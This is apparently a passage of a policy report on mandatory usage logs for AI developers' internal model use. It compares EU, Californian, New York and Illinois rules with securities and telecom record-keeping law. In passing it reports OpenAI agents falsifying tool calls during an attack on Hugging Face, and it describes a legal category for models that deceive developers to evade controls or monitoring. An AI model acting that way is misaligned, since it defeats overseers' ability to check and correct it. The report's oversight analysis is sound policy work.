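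The EU AI Act usually classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose, and recruitment is one of the listed purposes. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company providing both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it has to meet both sets of duties. A developer that used an unreleased model to rank job applicants in Europe would have to log that use and keep the logs. If its engineers used the same model to write training code for the next one, Article 12's logging requirement would not apply, although that use worries safety researchers more.

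The recruitment duty isn't in force yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A six-month retention period would have been long enough for the 2026 incidents described earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic told others about each one within 120 days. It would have been too short for Anthropic's contractor system, which ran without safety labels for eleven months.

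### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Measure 7.1 of the code requires signatories to tell the AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This addresses internal use more directly than anything in Article 12, but a developer could satisfy it with a paragraph saying that its staff use the model for coding and generating training data.

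It's unclear when the code applies to a model used only inside the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper argue that it usually does, because a company that connects a model to its own tools has put an AI system into service for its "own use", and Recital 97 of the Act treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. Delaney and colleagues say only that the EU rules "arguably" cover internal use. Under the same recital, models are exempt if they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. That supports Kwon and Casper's reading for the most capable models, though recitals only guide how courts interpret a law.

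Even so, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive little about internal models. Signatories have to submit a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. For in-house models, regulators would mainly see the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" of its processes. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about Recital 97, because an in-house model that counts as placed on the market should need a report. The AI Office could resolve this by stating when developers must submit a report on an in-house model.

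Signatories must keep documentation on a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after they place it on the market, so the period has no obvious starting date for a model that stays in-house. They must also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. Neither duty requires a log of who ran the model.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary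 of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The summary is two steps removed from the logs because it condenses an assessment, which condenses whatever evidence the developer considered. The state's online portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, accepts both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require developers to submit or keep the usage records behind either.

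The only retention period in California's SB 53 applies when a developer redacts a document it has to publish. The developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty doesn't cover the summaries of internal-use assessments, because they are confidential and never published. The developer also has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only in-house doesn't require a report.

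SB 53 creates an indirect duty to keep logs because developers must comply with their own published frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to log every internal agent session would break the law if it stopped. However, Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

The ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk is similarly limited because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that kept detailed logs would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a problem than one that kept none.

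Only staff with a "specific need to know" may read the internal-use reports, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. The state may pass incident reports and employees' complaints to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may redact trade secrets from the incident reports they pass on.

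Legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the changes included exempting assessments of internally used models from public disclosure and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law does not require audits.

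The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most categories apply only after a death, injury or catastrophe has happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls during an evaluation of their hacking skills, not of their honesty. But OpenAI could dispute that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and it would hold the logs needed to settle the question.

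### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in the amended text from the New York State Senate closely follow California's, including the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same five-year period for keeping redacted information.

The earlier version of the bill would instead have required a developer to keep its full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to the New York State Senate's text. This still wouldn't have covered usage, but it would have let an investigator work out which safety rules applied on a given date. In the example of job 501, which ran before the safety committee had approved the model for internal use, the investigator would have needed the rules in force on March 10.

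New York's law goes further than California's on two points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and large developers must register with the new oversight office and renew every two years. Kwon and Casper think registration partly solves the problem that a regulator can't request records from a company it doesn't know it regulates. However, the register doesn't list the models a company uses internally.

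The office might be able to use the amended act's rulemaking section to specify what records must support a summary, which would be quicker than passing another law.

### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months, similar to those the other two states require, and incident reports within 72 hours. Each incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

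The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one, and that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors will examine whether the developer complied with the act and assess its internal controls. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also regulates access to audit results and sets how long companies must keep them.

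An auditor needs records even if the law doesn't say which ones developers must keep. Suppose a developer's framework promises that software monitors every agent session, and an auditor arrives on January 1, 2029 to check the whole of 2028. If the developer deletes session text after 30 days, she can read about 8% of the year's sessions. If it keeps the text for six months, she can read about half. If it has kept metadata for the full year, she can match all of the year's sessions against the monitor's records. She could report missing records as a weakness in the developer's controls, which may prompt developers to keep more than the law requires.

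The audit can't easily cover matters that the framework leaves out. If the developer never promised to log research jobs that bypass its access service, the auditor may have no standard by which to fault the developer for not logging them.

A voluntary national agreement also provides for auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which has no legal force. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask for usage logs under the accord, but neither the auditor nor the government could use it to force a company to produce them.

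Bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. It would also ban companies that don't comply from deploying their models, but Kwon and Casper point out that the ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a model internally. Under *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed assessors would review the largest developers' frameworks, governance and monitoring of risks.

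### Whether summaries can replace logs

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the EU and US rules. First, both state laws they examine refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, which makes the scope of the rules ambiguous. Second, assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems change continuously. Third, regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist or what they do.

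The second gap is that a summary can reach the regulator after a model has been announced, as the dates for Claude Mythos Preview show. Anthropic's staff could use the model from February 24, and the company announced it on April 7, so a summary on March 31 would have reached the regulator before the announcement. If the same six-week period had begun on April 1, the announcement would have come in mid-May and the next summary only at the end of June. A log that the developer had to keep would at least let the regulator reconstruct those six weeks afterwards.

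A regulator also can't tell from a summary what an assessment overlooked. In the earlier example, the developer could send California an accurate account of its safety committee's decision on March 12 without mentioning that job 501 had run two days before, and the regulator would have no reason to ask about the job. Kwon and Casper note that the state laws require neither the underlying evaluation data nor raw incident logs, and that there is no mechanism for checking whether a summary is accurate.

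Summaries are still useful, because a company that has to write one every quarter must at least consider the risk. Logs can't replace them, because an access log records who used a model but not why management thought that use was safe.

### What researchers want developers to report

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Their full list of proposed disclosures is long, so they single out four that they believe offer the most benefit for the least burden. The table adds the record a checker could use to test each one.

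| Priority disclosure | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Concerning behaviors the developer monitors, and its planned responses | Alerts, and notes on how staff resolved them |
| How internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models | Evaluation results |
| Safeguards on internal models | Settings history, and the list of sessions the monitor covered |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Approvals in the code repository |

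A checker could recalculate only the last of these. If a developer reported reviewing 85% of 2,000 changes, the repository should contain about 1,700 approvals by qualified people. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments running at one time and how long each had been active, but gave these lower priority. These measures may be less useful to a regulator for judging risk, but they are easier to test against access logs.

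The guide by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes a single report meant to satisfy the EU, California and New York rules. Developers would explain whether a model or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. The evidence on opportunity would include how many people have each level of access and what the company monitors and logs. The guide recommends sending the material on employees to regulators in a confidential annex, since it could show an insider how to avoid detection.

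It also sets out when a new report is due. A system is in scope if it poses more risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or lacks safety filters. Adding one tool to a model the developer has already assessed wouldn't count. The developer should send a full update within 14 days if a change seriously undermines its case that internal use is safe. For Mythos Preview, a change on February 24 would have required a report by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Otherwise, a quarterly report can mostly repeat the last one, with updated access counts, security incidents and usage statistics.

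The laws don't require developers to follow these good-practice recommendations. A company that adopted the guide would need to keep logs to produce the access counts and usage statistics, but it would still choose which figures to report. The guide does ask developers to explain any evidence they leave out, which would make a missing figure easier to notice.

### Arguments over a duty to keep logs

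Kwon and Casper list continuous logging among several possible remedies, without endorsing any of them. Companies would keep auditable records of system changes, evaluations and incidents, which regulators might inspect periodically. Kwon and Casper warn that more intensive oversight would be more burdensome, and that regulators would need experts to interpret what they found.

Storage would be cheap, as the earlier estimate showed, so most of the cost would come from collecting complete records. Engineers would have to assign an owner to every shared account and record research jobs in a common register. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposed reports to come at the start, when a developer has to list all its internal models, but they didn't estimate that cost.

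*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that the software around AI agents already keeps transcripts, and proposes a signed statement linking those transcripts to the resulting code change. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which has a commercial interest because it sells software-supply tools, and the paper doesn't report any use of the system. The proposed format requires the name of the software that ran the agent but makes the name of the model optional, though a regulator checking internal use would need the model's name most.

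Companies have a stronger objection based on secrecy, because logs contain research plans. A law can require companies to keep records without requiring them to hand the records over, as SB 53 does for redacted text. But courts can order a company to produce evidence it still has, including in lawsuits brought by competitors. A law could restrict what regulators do with the logs, but keeping them out of private lawsuits would be harder and might protect wrongdoing.

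Rules about technology also become outdated quickly. A law written a few years ago might have required companies to keep prompts and answers without mentioning tool calls or agents that start other agents. Delaney and colleagues mention models that reason in a form other than human language, for which a log of readable text would be incomplete. Legislators could instead require records that let an outsider establish who ran which weights, when and for whom, and let an agency update the details. SB 53 already has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to some of its definitions every year, though they take effect only if legislators adopt them.

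Detailed rules may also discourage companies from doing more than the minimum. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any proposed standard as a ceiling. They also warn that pressure to disclose can make a company less willing to examine its own practices closely. A logging requirement could have that effect if regulators penalized developers for every embarrassing entry, so regulators should punish missing records more severely than records that reveal a mistake the developer reported.

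A limited record-keeping duty would answer most of these objections. Developers could keep metadata on internal use for three years and text for six months, and submit them only if a regulator or auditor asked. Storing both would cost about $3,300 a month for the 30,000 agents in the earlier estimates.

The law would still have to define which internal use it covered. Kwon and Casper suggest that a limit on cumulative inference would be harder to evade than a test based on what a system does, though it might not match the risk. A threshold of 100,000 accelerator-hours a month would cover any developer running more than about 1,400 agents around the clock, at the middle estimate of ten agents per accelerator. It would miss a company with a dozen staff using an unreleased model to write cyberattacks, because writing them takes very little computation.

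## Record-retention rules in securities and telecom law

Legislators who want AI developers to keep usage logs can look at how the securities and telecom industries handle records. US brokers have had to document their own business since the 1940s, and regulators routinely inspect those records. Phone companies have had to keep records of their customers' calls, but European courts have struck down the broadest version of that requirement.

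### What brokers must record

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-3, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists the records a broker must create. For each order, the broker must record the terms, the account, the times it received the order and sent it to market, the price and the employee responsible for the account. It must do this even if the order never goes through, and it must note any change or cancellation.

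If the order system can't record who typed an order, the rule also requires the broker to be able to produce a separate record that names the person. The broker must keep a list of its staff with every internal identification code it has given them. A similar requirement would have made it possible to identify the person behind job 501 in the earlier example, which ran under a shared account. The rule covers the broker's own trades as well as its customers' trades, so a broker can't avoid it by calling a trade internal.

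Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets the retention periods.

| Broker's record | Minimum retention period |
|---|---|
| Daily list of trades and cash movements, and the main ledgers | Six years |
| Order records | Three years |
| Messages sent and received about the business, including internal ones | Three years |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | Three years after the broker stops using them |
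| Reports that look for unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months, unless the broker can reproduce them on request |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

A broker must keep trading records, order records and messages easily accessible for the first two years. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of each required retention period.

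### Storage and outside access

Until 2022, a broker that kept records electronically under SEC Rule 17a-4 had to use write-once storage. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many brokers ran their business on systems that changed constantly, so they needed a separate write-once system for the regulator. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*, the SEC adopted an alternative to write-once storage on October 12, 2022, and brokers had to comply with the amended rule by May 3, 2023.

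A broker can now use ordinary storage if it keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify who made each change, where applicable, and let an inspector re-create the original record. The SEC wanted to give brokers more flexibility while protecting the authenticity of the originals.

The audit-trail alternative has two weaknesses that a rule for AI logs should avoid. First, the broker holds both the record and the trail, and nothing requires it to deposit a hash with an outsider. Second, WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the trail covers the daily record of trades but not each update during the day. If an AI rule worked the same way, someone could have edited the record of job 501 at 23:30 on March 10, less than an hour after the job started, and the trail would not show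 the change.

Rule 17a-4 also requires a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party to sign a promise to download records for regulators if the broker fails to do so. If another company stores the records, it normally has to file its own promise with the SEC to allow inspections. Since 2022, a cloud provider has been able to sign a weaker promise if the broker can access the records without the provider's help. The provider then agrees to assist "within its ability" and not to obstruct an inspection.

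SIFMA, the securities industry's lobby group, wants the SEC to stop requiring cloud providers to promise it access to brokers' records. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* quotes the group's claim that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" used a provider to reach a broker's documents. Even if that is true, the promise may still be useful, because a broker has less reason to refuse a request when the SEC can get the records from the provider. SIFMA also has an interest in ending the requirement, because it represents the companies that bear the cost.

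### Penalties for missing messages

Brokers' staff often discussed business by text message or WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms kept no copies. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million over this practice. The SEC (2024) reported more than $600 million in penalties against more than 70 firms in similar cases in fiscal year 2024, and more than $2 billion against more than 100 firms since December 2021. The SEC (2026) later counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, or about $24 million per action. There are probably fewer actions than firms because one action can cover several related companies.

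The rule requires the firm to keep messages about its business, so losing one is itself a violation. The SEC did not have to prove that any missing message contained evidence of fraud. If losing records were not a violation, or the fine for it were too small, a firm could gain by losing them. For example, if a developer's log would prove a breach that carried a $10 million fine, and the fine for a missing log were $1 million, the developer would save $9 million by deleting the log, even if the regulator always caught the deletion.

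In a 2026 statement issued after a change of administration, the SEC argued that these cases "identified no direct investor harm" and misinterpreted the law. That is a reasonable criticism of the size of the penalties, but weak evidence that the messages were harmless, because nobody can examine the ones that staff deleted.

Firms also complain that they couldn't tell what to keep. The rule covers messages relating to a broker's "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule, undefined, since 1961, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. SIFMA objects that the SEC holds firms strictly liable even when they have tried in good faith to comply, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA asks for a clearer scope and for safe harbors, conditions under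 which a firm would be protected from punishment.

The SEC may grant some of this. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned two proposals for October, one to clarify or remove the phrase. The SEC appears not to have issued that proposal by the end of November. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reported on November 30 that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers, who come under a separate rule.

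A rule on AI logs could create the same uncertainty if, like the state laws, it applied to "extensive" internal use without defining "extensive." Strict liability is easier to defend if the rule makes clear exactly which jobs a company has to log.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 leave each broker's records with the broker, while the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects order records in one database. The SEC ordered the exchanges in 2012 to build it, two years after the "flash crash", in which US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Investigators had needed months to work out what happened from the separate records of exchanges and brokers. The CAT follows each order for US shares and options from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or canceled, and its planners expected about 58 billion records a day.

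The Consolidated Audit Trail cost much more than estimated. By 2025 its annual budget was roughly $250 million, and the exchanges and brokers were disputing who should pay. That year a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost.

The database was also meant to identify the investor behind every order. Critics, including some SEC commissioners, objected that the government would be tracking millions of people not suspected of wrongdoing, and that the data would attract hackers. Supporters replied that a manipulator can spread orders across several brokers, so regulators need to recognize the same customer in each broker's records. The SEC gradually gave way, first dropping Social Security numbers and full birth dates, and later names and addresses.

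The SEC (2026) announced on November 20 that changes so far to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) had cut projected annual operating costs by more than $100 million and permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information. It also proposed replacing the rule behind the CAT with Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data, but to the SEC or its designee, and Congress would fund the SEC's costs. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, describes this as the end of decentralized governance. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the existing system remains in place for now.

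The central database lacks customers' names, but brokers still have to keep them under Rule 17a-3, so an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern in the database can ask the broker who was responsible. AI developers could similarly send regulators metadata that identifies each staff member by a code, and keep the list of names themselves. Each person's code would have to stay the same over time, or the regulator couldn't tell whether one person or twenty had used an unreleased model.

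### Phone records in the United States and Europe

A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule, 47 CFR 42.6, requires US phone companies that offer or bill toll calls to keep records for 18 months showing the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. In 1986, the FCC extended the period from six months because the Department of Justice wanted the records for criminal investigations.

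The FCC's rule covers the information needed to bill a toll call, which became a problem when companies began selling flat-rate plans. In 2006 the Department of Justice told the FCC that the rule had lost much of its value, because companies no longer billed many calls individually and some argued that they didn't have to keep records of those calls. A rule on AI logs that relied on billing data would have the same gap from the start, since developers don't bill their own staff.

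The European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and with what equipment. Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years. The directive covered calls, text messages, internet access and email, but prohibited companies from keeping the content of messages under its rules.

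Digital Rights Ireland, a privacy group, challenged the directive in the Irish courts, and more than 11,000 people joined a similar case in Austria. On April 8, 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help. But it found that data about communications, even without their content, could reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships in detail. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, whether or not they had any connection to a crime. It also failed to limit officials' access, for example by requiring a court or independent body to approve each request, and didn't require companies to store the data in the EU.

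Governments then tried to keep similar national laws, and the court explained in a series of judgments what they could do. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it rejected general retention for fighting crime but allowed targeted retention if the types of data, the people covered and the period were limited to what was strictly necessary. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it said that governments could, for example, target particular groups of people or places on objective grounds or, once an investigation had begun, order companies to preserve data they already held. They could also order general retention for a limited time if they faced a genuine and serious threat to national security.

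In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that imposed general retention, even though it set shorter periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other traffic data. Two years later, in another case brought by La Quadrature du Net, the court allowed general retention of internet addresses to identify copyright infringers. It required companies to store different kinds of data strictly apart, to prevent anyone from combining them into a picture of a person's private life.

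### Comparing the two kinds of rule

The table compares the broker rules with the two telecom rules. The last column uses the limited duty suggested earlier for AI developers, which no law yet imposes.

| | Brokers (Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | US toll calls | EU directive, 2006–2014 | Suggested AI duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | The broker | The phone company | Phone and internet companies | The developer |
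| Whose conduct it documents | The broker's and its staff's, along with customers' orders | Customers' | Customers' | The developer's staff and agents' |
| Metadata or content | Both | Metadata | Metadata | Both |
| Duration | Three to six years for most records | 18 months | Six months to two years | Three years for metadata, six months for text |
| Sanction for gaps | SEC penalties, and possible loss of registration | FCC fines | Set by each member state | Legislators would have to set one |

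A court annulled the telecom directive, even though brokers have to keep more sensitive material for longer. The main reason for the difference is whose conduct the records document. A broker's employee who sends a message about a trade is acting for a regulated firm and can expect the firm to keep it, whereas someone phoning a doctor is not acting for the phone company. European law draws the same distinction. In May 2014, about five weeks after the annulment, the EU adopted a financial-markets law that requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages related to clients' orders and keep them for five years.

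Logs of internal AI use are much more like brokers' records than phone data. They record employees using the company's model for the company's work, and much of the text comes from AI agents, which have no privacy to protect. The EU court's decisions on phone data would therefore not rule out a duty to keep such logs, though European data-protection and employment law would still apply.

The comparison changes if a regulator also wants customers' text. A checker who suspected a developer of labeling internal work as customer use would find the evidence in the prompts stored under customer accounts. But a law requiring developers to keep every customer's prompts would mean storing the private questions of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, and conversations reveal more than a list of phone numbers. Comparing token totals with a sample of business customers, as described earlier,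 would intrude far less.

### What AI rules could borrow

Several parts of the broker rules would need little change to apply to AI developers. A developer could name a senior executive who is personally responsible for producing logs, with deputies who know how the systems work. It could keep each version of its safety rules for three years after replacing it. It could also be required to keep its logs after it stopped developing models.

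The duty to record discrepancies is a less obvious candidate. Brokers must keep a ledger of differences between the securities on their books and those they count. An AI developer could keep a similar ledger of accelerator-hours that it can't match to its job records, adding the cause of each gap once staff find it. A checker would learn more from a year of small, explained gaps than from accounts that balanced perfectly every month.

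Regulators could treat unlogged jobs the way they treat missing messages. If running an unreleased model on an engine that kept no records were an offense in itself, a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the model had done. It would need only physical evidence that the job took place, which an outsider can sometimes get from a cloud provider or from the chips. Because of measurement errors like the 3% in the earlier accounts, the regulator should ask about an unexplained gap before imposing a fine.

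The telecom cases support the earlier idea of keeping text for a short default period and suspending deletion once an inquiry begins, since the EU court allows similar preservation orders for phone data. As with the Medicare portal, the order would come too late if the text were kept for only 30 days.

The direct work of keeping records seems modest. The SEC estimates that about 3,298 brokers each spend an average of 254 hours a year complying with Rule 17a-4, or a little over six weeks of one person's work. Many of those brokers are small, and they already have systems designed around the rule, so a large AI developer should expect to spend far more time in its first years.

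### No license and no established examiner

A broker must register to do business, and the SEC can suspend or revoke that registration, but an AI developer doesn't need a license to run a model on its own machines. New York's new register lists large developers but doesn't license them. A regulator therefore has to rely on fines or court orders, and the fines in the new laws are small. California's maximum is $1 million, while penalties in the SEC's cases over missing messages averaged $24 million. The California maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the state's heaviest duties.

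The SEC and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, also inspect brokers regularly and know what their records should look like, and the rules say in detail how to deliver the files. Nobody has that experience with inference-job records, and two developers may record the same job in incompatible ways. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could begin to gain that experience, especially if the state gave them a common format. A developer may also be slower than a broker to hand over its records, since it has no license to lose. The cloud provider's promise to give a regulator access, which SIFMA considers unnecessary for brokers, could therefore be more useful for AI developers' records.

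### Volume

The number of records is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The CAT's planners expected about 1,800 times as many records a day as Anthropic's agents made decisions in August. The CAT was expensive because it had to combine records from many companies and let investigators search them together. A handful of AI developers could send metadata to a regulator for much less.

Text is different because AI agents would write far more of it than a broker's staff. If a large broker has 50,000 employees who each write 3,000 words a day, they produce 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens. The 30,000 agents in the earlier estimate write 130 billion tokens a day, 650 times as much. The broker's compliance staff already rely on software and samples to review messages, and an examiner of AI logs would have to rely on them almost entirely. She would therefore have to test the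 software as well as the logs.

### No counterparty

A broker's records are easier to trust because other people hold matching ones. If a broker sells 1,000 shares, the buyer's broker records a purchase of 1,000 shares, the clearing house settles the trade and the customer receives a confirmation. Even a trade for the broker's own account has someone on the other side. To hide a trade, a broker would have to persuade the others to leave it out of their records too. Similarly, a message missing from a firm's archive may still be on the recipient's phone.

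When a developer's engineer sends a prompt to the developer's own model, both ends of the exchange belong to the same company, so outsiders' records can't confirm that this particular job ran or which model it used. Of the four differences, this one weakens the comparison with securities law the most. If a legislator copied Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 word for word, examiners would still lack the matching records that help them enforce those rules in securities law.

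The outside log suggested earlier, which would have to confirm each job before the engine started it, could partly substitute for a counterparty because its operator would hold a second copy of the record, as the buyer's broker does. But unlike a trade, which requires a counterparty, a model can run on an engine that never contacts the log.
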